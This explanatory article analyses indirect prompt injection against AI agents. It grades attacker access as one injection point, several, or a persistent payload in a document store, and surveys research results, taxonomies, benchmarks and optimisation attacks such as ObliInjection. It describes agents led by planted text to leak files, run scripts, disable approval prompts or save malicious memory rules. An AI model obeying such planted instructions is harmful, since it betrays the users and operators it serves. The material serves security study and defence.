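# Attacker access in indirect prompt injection: one injection point, several, or a persistent payload in retrieved data

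## How planted text reaches an AI agent

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a document, and the agent follows them as if they were legitimate. An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained to generate text and follow written instructions) with tools that let it take actions such as searching a mailbox, opening a page or sending a message. The attacker doesn't need a login or any contact with the agent, and only has to write something that the agent will later read.

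The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the direct and indirect forms by who the attacker is. The user carries out a direct injection, whereas an indirect one comes from whoever owns or supplies the outside content, and the user is usually a victim.

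How much harm such an attacker can do depends a good deal on where they can plant text that the agent will read.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a manufacturer gives its office staff an AI assistant that can read and send their mail, browse the web, and search an internal store of contracts, policies, meeting notes and old support tickets. An employee asks it to find out why a customer's pump order is late and draft a reply.

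The assistant handles this in a loop. InfoQ (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The software packages the user's message with its set-up information and sends the whole thing to the model as a prompt. The model's output may include a tool call, in which case the software runs the tool, collects the output, adds it to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message for the user. For the late pump order, the passes might go like this:

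| Pass | What the assistant does | Text that joins the prompt | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the request | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the request | The company and the employee |
| 2 | Searches the mailbox for the order | Three emails | The supplier, or anybody who has the employee's address |
| 3 | Opens a shipping-status page | The page's text, including parts a browser doesn't display | The site's owner, or anybody who can post there |
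| 4 | Searches the document store | Several passages | Colleagues, and outsiders whose tickets or contracts the company has filed |
| 5 | Drafts the reply | Nothing from outside | The model |

Each place in the right-hand column that an attacker can write to and the agent may read from is an *injection point*. The text the attacker plants there is the *payload*.

Text from an early pass generally stays in the prompt, so an email from pass 2 is still there in pass 5, when the model decides what to write and whom to send it to. The context window limits how much text can accumulate. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines it as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. OpenAI says an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The employee in the example asked one question and chose none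 of the sources. A longer task could take in far more outside text than anyone would want to check.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

A person reading the supplier's email would know that it came from the supplier, and that a supplier has no business giving orders about the company's files. The trouble for the model starts with how the software builds the prompt. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) puts the construction in one line. Let *p* be the prompt that describes the task, *d* the data, and || the operation of joining two strings end to end. The model 𝓕 then evaluates

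𝓕(*p* || *d*).

The result of the join is one string, and nothing in the operation stops *d* from containing instructions of its own.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and developers have largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into, say, a web form's name field, and the database runs them. The fix is the parameterised query, which passes the input to the database engine separately from the command, so the engine can never interpret it as one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. He writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", meaning that the model predicts a continuation of all the text so far and has no separate channel for commands. In his example, a job candidate hides an instruction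 in a CV, and the recruiter's CV-scoring system may act on it.

Developers label the parts of a model's input with role tags, which identify text as the operator's instructions, the user's message or a tool's output. They train the model to give the first two more authority than the third. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but says they don't create a hard security boundary.

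In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how role tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's own effect. They then wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output, which is roughly the situation of a command hidden in a web page. If the tag determined which role the model assigned to the text, the classifier should have reported "tool" nearly every time. On average it gave "user" a probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never reached 20%, so the wording, which an attacker controls, outweighed the operator's tag.

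This seems to matter for behaviour too. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file while it summarised a web page, and sorted them by how strongly the planted command registered as user text. Success rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. (The probes cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters; whether the largest commercial models work the same way is an open question.)

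Current models often ignore instructions planted in an email, but their operators can't count on it. In another of the paper's experiments, a plain planted command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against every model but one, against which it succeeded in 26%. When the planted text also imitated the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to 56–70%.

### How a document store feeds the prompt

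It is fairly clear how an agent comes to read a piece of text in a mailbox or browser. A document store adds a stage, because it may hold millions of passages and the software must pick a few. The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the software gives the model passages from a searchable store of text, the *retrieval corpus*, before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method.

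Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into chunks, and a second, smaller model called an encoder turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that are close together. Lewis and colleagues split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each.

When a query *x* arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector **q**(*x*) as well. The retriever then compares it with the vector **d**(*z*) of each chunk *z*. Lewis and colleagues scored a chunk by the inner product of the two, which means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up:

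score(*z*, *x*) = **d**(*z*)ᵀ **q**(*x*).

Many systems use cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists both measures as standard. The software keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores (*top-k retrieval*) and puts them into the prompt with the query.

OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives an example of such scores for a query asking when we went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, though it shares no words with the query. A sentence about eating a moon cake has several words in common with the query but scores 28%.

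The retrieval score depends only on the text of the chunk and the query. The system therefore ranks a supplier's support ticket the same way as a memo from the finance director, unless the operator adds a filter on where files came from.

Chunk size and overlap also affect whether an attacker's text stays in one piece. By default, OpenAI's service splits files into 800-token chunks, each overlapping the next by 400 tokens, and returns up to 10 chunks per search (a developer can raise this to 50). Any planted passage of up to 400 tokens therefore appears whole in at least one chunk, wherever it falls in the file. If the chunks didn't overlap, as in the original Wikipedia index, the same passage could be split between two of them.

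Lewis and colleagues' 2020 design also handled retrieved passages differently. Their model processed each passage separately with the query, and the resulting probabilities were then combined. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that send the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message to the model as a single stream. If one of ten retrieved chunks is planted, it therefore sits in the same prompt as the nine legitimate ones and the operator's rules.

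Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage of RAG that operators could update what the system knows by replacing the index, without retraining the model. The same property lets an attacker change what the assistant tells people by adding a document to the corpus. The document has no effect until a query retrieves it among the top *k* results, but there are methods for making that happen.

### From demonstrations to success rates

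Greshake and colleagues built a test assistant similar to the company's. It could search, read the user's open page, fetch other pages, read and send mail, look through an address book and keep notes. They ran it on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools that returned prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by putting instructions in invisible comments on web pages saved to their own machine. The Edge browser's sidebar passed these pages to the model. The planted instructions steered the assistants, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat's filters blocked some requests when a user typed them but not when they came from a web page.

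The paper's list of delivery routes is less dated than the models it tested. An attacker can place text where a search may find it, such as a public website or a code repository, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it. A short first payload may direct the agent to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The paper gives worked examples but no success rates, and not all of the attacks were robust. For example, an attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective inside larger programs.

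Later researchers usually measure the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. For instance, Ahmed and colleagues tested a three-part defence on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which are all older models now. They report that it cut the rate from 71.4% to 11.3% over a mixture of direct and indirect attacks.

A rate like this needs some care. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) insists on separating the presence of an injection in the model's input from the success of the attack, since a model may receive a payload and carry on with its task. For a payload in a document store there is an earlier hurdle as well, and the chance of success for a given request is

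P(success) = P(the payload enters the prompt) × P(the attacker's goal is achieved, given that it does).

Suppose one relevant query in five retrieves the planted document, and the attack works half the time when it does. A test that pastes the payload straight into the prompt will measure a 50% success rate. An attacker who plants the document and waits will succeed on 10% of relevant queries. Both figures are correct, but the first assumes the payload is already in the prompt, while the second includes the chance that it is never retrieved.

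### Writing, knowing and testing

An attacker's strength depends on at least three abilities, and an attacker can easily have some without the others. Calling an attacker "strong" or "weak", as is common, combines them into a single scale.

An attacker's access has three parts: where they can write, what they know about the system, and how often they can try an attack and see the result. Knowledge of the system can include its standing instructions, its retrieval settings, and perhaps the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). An attacker may have one kind of access without the others. A clerk at a pump supplier can put text into an employee's mailbox but may know nothing about the assistant that reads it. A former contractor might remember the assistant's instructions word for word but be unable to place text where the assistant will read it. A stranger who subscribes to the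 same commercial product can test phrasings all day on their own copy but have no way to place them in the company's data.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the attacker's access, knowledge and number of queries separately. Their attacker can add text to the knowledge base through legitimate channels such as product reviews and support tickets, but has no access to the model's weights and doesn't know the system prompt. The attacker can also send unlimited queries, which can make up for some of the missing knowledge because repeated queries may reveal what the system prompt contains.

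An attacker who knows a model's weights can compute, token by token, which changes to a payload make the model more likely to comply. Chhabra and colleagues describe versions of this attack for indirect injection. But attackers can often manage without the weights. Greshake and colleagues stressed that prompt injection requires almost no knowledge of the model or control over it. Ye and colleagues imitated a model's reasoning in attacks that used neither its weights nor any trial and error against it.

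An attacker who can test against the agent can mount an *adaptive attack*, revising it in response to how the agent or its defence behaves. David C thinks most attackers will need to refine their attempts, and advises operators to log failed tool calls because these may expose an attack early. This works when the attacker practises on the live system, but won't catch a subscriber who practises privately on their own setup.

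Researchers grade an attacker's *access* only by where the attacker can write, which may be at one injection point, at several in the same task, or in data that agents read repeatedly. Experiments that vary access need to hold the attacker's other two abilities fixed. If an experiment adds both a second injection point and a hundred more attempts, researchers can't tell which of the two caused a higher success rate.

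## How attacker access is graded

In the earlier example, an employee wants to know why a pump order is late. If a clerk at the supplier can email that employee but has no other way in, the clerk controls one injection point in the task and has *single-point access*. If the clerk also runs the shipping-status page, the assistant will read two pieces of the clerk's text while it works on one request, and the clerk has *multi-point access*. *Persistent access* means that the attacker's text stays in data that one or more agents read repeatedly. The clerk would gain it by opening a support ticket that the manufacturer files in its document store, because the assistant may retrieve the ticket whenever anyone asks about that pump.

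This grading combines distinctions made in the published schemes described below, none of which uses exactly these three steps.

### How many points, and for how long

The three grades combine two separate measures of access: how many points the attacker controls in a task, and how long agents keep reading the attacker's text. Any combination of the two is possible, so the grades don't form a single scale with persistence at the top.

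| | Agents read the text in one task | Agents read the text in many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One point | An email to one employee | A support ticket in the document store |
| Several points | An email and a shipping page that the assistant opens for the same request | Several tickets about the same pump, which searches tend to return together |

The single support ticket is only one injection point, but it is persistent. Ahmed and colleagues, summarising the first research on indirect injection, say it is dangerous because one malicious document can affect any number of users. An attacker who controls four sources in a single task has more injection points than the ticket's author, but reaches only one employee, once.

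The number of injection points is the number of places where the attacker can write, which can differ from the number of copies the model reads. When chunks overlap, as they do by default in OpenAI's service, a planted sentence or two will usually fall inside two neighbouring chunks. If both rank among the top *k*, the model reads the passage twice although the attacker wrote it once.

Persistence should be measured by the number of tasks in which an agent might read the injected text, not by how long the text stays in storage. A ticket about a discontinued pump may sit unread for two years, while a new travel policy could come up forty times in its first morning. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes instructions that lie dormant in databases until some condition leads an AI system to process them. One task can offer several chances, because an agent may search the store more than once.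 *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, treats each retrieval step as a new opportunity to encounter injected content.

### Whether the attacker can edit the text later

The clerk can't change an email after sending it, but can rewrite the shipping page at any time. This difference matters most for persistent access, where an edit made in March can affect everyone who asks in April.

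*Securing RAG* (2025), a risk assessment of systems that answer from a document store, lists adding, modifying and removing documents as ways to corrupt the store directly. If the system fills its store by scraping outside pages, an attacker who can't change the store may be able to edit one of those pages instead. The edit takes effect only when the system next scrapes the page.

An attacker who can edit content after publishing it can get past a review by publishing something harmless, waiting for approval and then changing it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists this among the attacks on add-on tools, under the name "rug pull". A reviewer who checked the original would have no reason to suspect the new version unless the system kept a record of versions.

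Editing also lets an attacker replace a payload that failed. An attacker who can also see the results can run an adaptive attack through a document already in place. Even without seeing them, the attacker can swap in a new payload, or delete the text after it has worked so that an investigator finds a clean page.

Some attackers gain the ability to update their instructions only after the first attack succeeds. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that carries material from MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems), describes a February 2026 demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer. The attacker initially controlled one web page, which the agent OpenClaw read once. A hidden instruction on the page caused the agent to run a malicious script, which planted instructions in its future system prompts. Through those planted instructions, the attacker could issue new commands.

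An attack can also have lasting effects after its text is gone. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which Microsoft patched in August 2025. Text in an issue or code comment could lead Copilot to switch on a setting that let all its later tool calls run without the user's approval. Deleting the comment would not have switched the setting back. Here, "persistent" means that agents can keep reading the attacker's text, so the changed setting alone does not make the attack persistent, and the comment may have been a one-off injection point.

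### Attacker levels in other schemes

Maloyan and Namiot have the nearest thing to an existing scale of access, although they designed it for coding assistants. It has three levels, and each includes the abilities of the level below:

- A content injector can place text in issues, pull requests, code comments, documentation and web pages.
- A tool publisher can also publish tools, extensions or skills (packaged sets of instructions) that a developer may install.
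- A network attacker can also intercept traffic between the assistant and its tools, or redirect it to a different server.

At no level can the attacker modify the agent's system prompt directly or intercept the main channel between the user and the agent.

These levels classify attackers by the position they hold, which helps in deciding whom to worry about, but they don't measure how much of an attacker's text an agent will read. Someone who leaves one comment that one developer's assistant reads once is a content injector, and so is someone who has planted text in the documentation of fifty projects, where assistants have been reading it for years. A network attacker is two levels higher but might be able to alter only a single response.

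Maloyan and Namiot cover persistence in a separate classification of attacks by how they spread. A single-shot attack finishes in one interaction. A persistent attack establishes continuing access, for instance by changing the agent's settings, corrupting its memory or installing a scheduled job. A viral attack copies itself through pull requests, software packages or other agents. All three categories describe what happens after the agent follows the injected instructions. If the clerk's ticket stays in the store and makes the assistant give a wrong answer to each of 200 employees, but doesn't copy itself, each of those attacks is single-shot in this classification even though the clerk's access is persistent.

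*INFUSE*, a benchmark by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), tests agents that work through a command line. In its threat model, the adversary controls "one or more" surfaces before the task begins. A surface is a type of place the agent reads from, such as a source file, a configuration file or the output of another program. The benchmark's software can plant a payload on one surface or several, and can make it one-shot or persistent. In the main description of a test run, however, the instruction goes into one surface inside a fresh container (an isolated copy of the working environment), so the resulting success rates seem to describe single-point access in a single task.

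Nguyen and colleagues also record which of 12 types of input each payload came through. This helps an operator who wants to know whether log files are riskier than project documentation. It doesn't show what happens when the same attacker controls both, unless the tests compare one type of input with two while keeping the task and the attack the same.

General security catalogues make fewer distinctions between levels of attacker access. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models, as Maloyan and Namiot note. The ranking compares types of vulnerability, so an attacker with one email falls under the same entry as an attacker with a lasting foothold in a document store. The ATLAS material similarly lists HiddenLayer's demonstration as an example of indirect injection, with no separate category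 for the lasting control it gave the attacker over the agent.

### The nine-dimension taxonomy

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, presents the most detailed recent scheme. It labels each attack along nine dimensions, with two categories in each. It includes a dimension only if it captures something the others miss and if changing the category affects which defences apply. The labels depend on the user's task and the system as well as the planted text, because an instruction to send a report somewhere may be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another.

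| Dimension | What the label records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Whether the system's policy trusts the source | Untrusted, trusted |
| Fragmentation | Whether one payload contains the whole attack | Single-payload, multi-payload |
| Presentation visibility | Whether a person viewing the source would see the text | Visible, hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | Whether a reader could understand it without decoding or translation | Directly interpretable, transformation required |
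| Conditionality | Whether the instruction waits for a stated condition | Unconditional, conditional |
| Agent state modification | Whether the attack aims to change what the agent retains for later tasks | Non agent modifying, agent modifying |
| Topic relation | Whether the attack concerns the subject of the user's task | Off-topic, on-topic |
| Intended effect | Whether it aims to change the agent's actions or only their content | Tool-selection manipulation, content-only manipulation |
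| Original-task completion | Whether the attacker wants the user's task to fail or to go through | Task disrupting, task preserving |

Fragmentation and agent state modification are labels for the attack. They resemble the number of injection points and persistence, but the attacker's access can be quite different from what they suggest.

An attack is multi-payload only if it needs complementary instructions or data from more than one payload. In an attack on Devin, a coding agent, two web pages each supplied part of the instruction, so the attacker had to control both. Copying one complete instruction into four tickets is still a single-payload attack, because any one copy is enough. The single-payload label therefore covers both these *redundant payloads* and an instruction sent in a single email. A multi-payload attack doesn't always require several injection points, either. If an agent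 opens the same web page twice and the attacker edits it in between, one page can deliver both parts.

The agent state modification label depends on the attacker's goal. It is "agent modifying" if the planted text is meant to cause a lasting change to the agent's memories, preferences, skills or configuration. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, a document contained an instruction to save a malicious rule to memory, and the agent needed to read it only once. A ticket containing an instruction for every assistant that retrieves it to take the same one-off action is "non agent modifying", even if this happens hundreds of times.

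An attacker with four copies of an instruction in a shared store, available to every employee for a year, gets the same two labels as an attacker who sends one email. Chang and colleagues designed the taxonomy to match attacks with defences, so this isn't a mistake, but the labels can't replace a statement of the attacker's access, and an evaluation needs to report both.

The source label is closer to access, since it depends on where the payload sits. An email from outside the company may count as untrusted, while the same text from a colleague's account counts as trusted. Chang and colleagues point out that the label can change during an attack. Once an agent has stored a malicious rule from an untrusted document, the rule may return in a later task as trusted guidance.

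### What existing benchmarks cover

Chang and colleagues applied their labels to nine benchmarks, including *AgentDojo* by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), which tests agents on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Most of the nine focus on visible, plainly worded, unconditional attacks that fit in one payload and don't change the agent's stored state. The rarer properties appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them. StepJack covers multi-payload attacks, and Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo cover attacks on an agent's memory.

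LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 unique attack samples from a public competition, but all of them target an email assistant in one of four scenarios. Researchers could learn more about phrasing by collecting more attempts in the same scenarios, but they would learn very little about attacker access.

To see which properties appear together, Chang and colleagues took the dimensions two at a time. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of categories, giving

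36 × 4 = 144 combinations.

Together, the nine benchmarks leave 19 of the 144 combinations untested (13%). Each dimension has one category, such as "hidden", "multi-payload" or "agent modifying", that generally takes more work to construct or needs a more capable system. Of the 36 combinations that pair two of these categories, 15 are untested (42%), compared with four of the other 108.

Even these figures may overstate how well benchmarks cover attacker access. A combination counts as tested if at least one benchmark includes it, and the taxonomy has no category for redundant copies or for a shared document that many agents read. Researchers could fill all 144 cells without comparing one injection point with three, or a payload that is read once with one that is read 200 times.

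Chang and colleagues also ran a small experiment on what narrow testing can miss. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office tasks and had a model rewrite each one so that the attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic, and targeted only the content of an action. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, resisted all 40 original attacks without an added defence, but attacks succeeded in seven of the rewritten cases (17.5%). The rewriting sometimes changed the user's task and the criterion for success too, so the increase can't be attributed to the new properties alone. The result is still decent evidence that a model can resist every attack in a familiar set and fail on similar ones. The experiment didn't change the injection points or the agent's stored state, so it provides no estimate of how much extra access would increase attack success.

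### The arithmetic of exposure

A calculation shows why the number of injection points and the length of exposure both matter. In the earlier formula for success, let *r* be the chance that the agent reads the payload in a given task, and *s* the chance that the attack then works. With one injection point, the attacker's chance of success in one task is *rs*.

With *n* redundant payloads, the attacker fails only if every copy fails. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

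1 − (1 − *rs*)ⁿ.

The same reasoning applies to one persistent payload over *T* tasks, where the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *rs*)ᵀ.

*Complementary payloads* work only if the agent reads all the parts and combines them. If the agent reads each of *m* parts independently with probability *r*, it reads them all with probability *r*ᵐ, and the attacker's chance of success in one task is *r*ᵐ*s*.

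This calculation uses *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.04. All of its values are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Attacker's access | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One point, one task | 0.5 × 0.04 | 2% |
| Three redundant points, one task | 1 − 0.98³ | 5.9% |
| Three complementary parts, one task | 0.5³ × 0.04 | 0.5% |
| One persistent point, 200 tasks | 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ | 98% |

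Two extra copies almost triple the attacker's chance of success. With a persistent payload, a 2% risk per task rises to near certainty over 200 tasks. The chance that the attack has succeeded at least once passes 50% at the 35th task. Detection speed makes a large difference, because the chance is only 33% if the operator finds and removes the document after 20 tasks.

Splitting the instruction into three parts cuts the attacker's chance of success by three-quarters, from 2% to 0.5%. An attacker might accept this if each part looks harmless to a filter. To restore the 2% chance, the reassembled instruction would have to work 16% of the time once the agent had read it, compared with 4% for the undivided version. Persistence can also make up for the loss, because if all three parts stay in the store, a 0.5% chance per task becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 200 tasks.

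An attacker who can edit the payload can change its success rate, *s*, over time. Suppose the attacker leaves the original payload in place for 20 tasks, then replaces it with one that works 20% of the time. Over 40 tasks, the chance of at least one success is 99%, compared with 55% if the attacker never changes the payload.

### What the independence assumption hides

The formulas for redundant and persistent payloads are exact only if attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A model that ignores an instruction in an email will probably ignore the same words on a web page a moment later. The opposite extreme from independence is a model that treats every copy in a task identically. Extra copies then help only by making it more likely that the model reads at least one. With three injection points, that chance is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so the attacker succeeds 3.5% of the time instead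 of 5.9%. Under this assumption, no number of copies could raise the success rate above *s*, which is 4%.

Repeated tasks raise the same problem on a larger scale. An average attack success rate of 2% could mean that every agent has a 2% chance of failing in each task, or that a tenth of agents fail 20% of the time and the rest never do. The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Yet if an attacker's text meets one randomly chosen agent 200 times, the chance of at least one success is 98% in the first case and about 10% in the second. The second figure is so much lower because only a tenth of agents are vulnerable, though a vulnerable agent will almost certainly fail at least once in 200 tries.

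Whether this protects anyone depends on which agents read the document. Suppose instead that 200 different agents each read it once, and that 20 of them are vulnerable, each with a 20% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A planted ticket that only one company's assistant can retrieve may resemble the first situation, since all the company's employees use the same model with the same settings. A popular web page is more like the second, because agents from many companies read it, eventually including vulnerable ones.

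An attack's success rate can vary by query as well as by agent. The clerk's ticket might succeed fairly often when employees ask about late deliveries and never when they ask about invoices. Two hundred tasks about invoices would then add nothing to the attacker's chances. To use the formula for *T* tasks, an operator therefore needs success rates for particular agents and kinds of request, since a benchmark average may be badly misleading.

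### The access AgentDojo gives an attacker

*AgentDojo* is a useful example of these issues because other evaluations use both its test set and its software. The 2024 version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four environments. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every task with every goal in the same environment, which produces 629 test cases.

The simulated mailboxes, files and web pages contain placeholders where an attack may insert text. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that would solve it. A helper function uses that list to return all the placeholders that appear in the outputs of the tools the task needs. The paper's example attack then writes the same complete instruction into each of these placeholders.

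The number of injection points varies from task to task. The attacker has single-point access when the tools needed for a task expose one placeholder, and multi-point access with redundant payloads when they expose several. Chang and colleagues' taxonomy classes both cases as single-payload and so does not distinguish them. A researcher could also use the software to test complementary payloads, since it would let an attack return different text for each placeholder.

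AgentDojo's method also makes *r* high, because it puts the payload in material that the agent has to read if it follows the expected steps. The success rate therefore mostly reflects what the agent does after reading, which makes the method a sensible test of a model's resistance. An attacker outside the laboratory can't look up which documents a task will need, so estimating that attacker's success rate requires multiplying the measured rate by a smaller *r*.

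These tests don't include persistence. Each case has one user task, and Debenedetti and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't yet cover a user who gives an agent several tasks over time without resetting its context. They say an attacker might exploit that setting by telling the agent to wait for a later task that calls for the right tools.

The same assumptions carry over when other evaluators adopt the benchmark. NIST, the US standards agency, based its agent hijacking tests of Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. In each scenario, an agent works on one legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack. Because the set-up guarantees that encounter, these success rates also leave out *r*.

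Suppose a test case fills three placeholders and the attack succeeds in 10% of runs. If the agent reads all three copies and each has an independent chance of working, a single copy would succeed about 3.5% of the time. If the agent treats all the copies alike, a single copy would also succeed 10% of the time. The 10% total is consistent with both possibilities, so a researcher would have to run the same case with one placeholder filled and then with all three to learn which is closer to the truth.

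The amount of text the attacker controls may also matter. In the paper's results, attacks on the messaging tasks succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this may be because the attacker controls a large fraction of what the tools return in those tasks. The four environments also differ in their tools, tasks and attacker goals, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of access.

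## What one injection point can do

A clerk who can send one email to one employee has about as little access as an attacker can have. The attack works only if the assistant reads the email and then does what it says. The exposure formulas took the chance of the second step, *s*, as given. In experiments with a single planted text, *s* has ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the other text in the prompt, when in the task the agent reads the payload, the channel that carries it, and how much practice the attacker has had.

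### One review among a hundred

Amazon uses a language model to summarise customer reviews. If a model reads a hundred reviews and an attacker wrote one of them, a simple payload in that review generally has little influence. Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, planted one text among 100 product reviews, 6 news articles or 10 Wikipedia passages. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced a set message, for instance that the product was useless. A hand-written payload succeeded 5.9% of the time on the reviews, averaged over seven models with public weights. It was designed to come last in the data, and clean text after it weakens it considerably. An attacker usually can't arrange to come last, because they don't know which other reviews the shop will include or how it will order them.

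Two earlier attacks use a computer search to choose their wording. With 1 planted review in 100, Neural Exec succeeded 7.0% of the time against Llama-4-17B, a Meta model, and JudgeDeceiver succeeded 0.2% of the time. Neural Exec optimises its text for one fixed order of the reviews. JudgeDeceiver tries the planted text in different places but never shuffles the others. The 0.2% is unrepresentative, though, since JudgeDeceiver averaged 56.8% across all seven models on the same reviews. (Neural Exec averaged 7.1%.)

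ObliInjection, the attack that Wang and colleagues designed, searches for a text that works in any order. Let *p* be the prompt that describes the task, *x* the planted text, *C* a random selection of clean texts, π a random ordering, and *y* the response the attacker wants. The search looks for the *x* that minimises

L(*x*) = 𝔼[ −log P(*y* | *p* || π(*C*, *x*)) ],

where 𝔼 is the average over selections and orderings. The quantity in brackets is small when the model is likely to answer *y*, and it grows quickly as that likelihood approaches zero.

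An example with illustrative numbers shows the effect of averaging the loss over two possible orderings. Candidate text A makes the model answer *y* with probability 0.5 in the first ordering and 0.01 in the second, so its loss is (0.69 + 4.61) / 2 = 2.65. Candidate B has a probability of 0.2 in both, so its loss is 1.61. The search selects B, even though A has the higher average probability, because A nearly always fails in the second ordering.

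Ten texts can appear in about 3.6 million different orders, so the search has to estimate the average from a random sample of orders in each round. A candidate may do well in one sample by chance, so the search keeps its five best candidates, retests them every round and ranks them by their running averages. The attacker doesn't need the real reviews. In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote stand-ins from little more than the product's name and category.

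The resulting payloads succeeded 99.0% of the time on the reviews, 98.7% on the news articles and 99.6% on the Wikipedia questions. The lowest success rate among the 21 combinations of model and task was 93.8%. On tasks not used in the search, average success rates were still 96–98%. For most of the models, the search took less than four hours on a single graphics processor.

Wang and colleagues' comparisons suggest that their new search method accounts for more of the gain than averaging over orders does, although they present the unknown order as the central difficulty. When they kept the new search method but optimised for one fixed order, the attack still succeeded 85–91% of the time, depending on the task. When they averaged over orders but used an older search method, success fell to 28–62%.

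The experiments provide weaker evidence on whether the payload's share of the context matters. Success was about 99% whether the attacker wrote one text in six, one in ten or one in a hundred. The search also used only ten reviews at a time, and its payloads still succeeded among a hundred. So a well-optimised payload doesn't seem to need a large share of the prompt. But the three tasks also differ in what the model has to do and in the length of their texts, and one review in a hundred may not be 1% of the words, since the reviews range from 2 tokens to 1,357. A direct test would place the same payload in the same task among 10, 50 and 100 reviews. The effect of position is also unclear, because the reported success rates are averages over random orders. An average of 57% could hide large differences between positions, though an average of 99% leaves little room for any position to be safe.

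All of these figures are for attackers who have the target model's weights. For closed models, Wang and colleagues optimised the text against five open models at once, hoping it would transfer. It succeeded 24.0% of the time against GPT-4o. They then estimated the loss on GPT-4o itself, using the probabilities that OpenAI's interface can return for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. After 120,000 queries, success reached 95.2%, and payloads tuned this way also succeeded 87.3% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker controls one text among many in all of these tests, so the rise from 24.0% to 95.2% comes entirely from what the attacker could learn by querying the model.

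Getting a model to produce a set phrase is also easier than what most attackers of agents would want to do. The supplier's clerk might want the assistant to forward a contract, so the assistant would have to call the right tool with the right address.

### When the agent reads the payload

An agent that makes several tool calls may come across the payload in any of their outputs. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied which single tool output contained the payload and kept the rest of the attack the same. The study used 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, each with an expected sequence of three tool calls. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's email address, file path or other target appeared in a real action, such as a message the agent sent.

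Against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the attack succeeded 60% of the time when the first tool carried the payload, 20% when the second did, 10% when the third did, and never when the fourth or fifth did. These rates also depend on how often the agent reached the payload, so the decline is not strong evidence that later payloads are weaker.

| Tool call that carries the payload | Trials in which the agent reached it (of 20) | Successful attacks | Success over all 20 trials | Success once reached |
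|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

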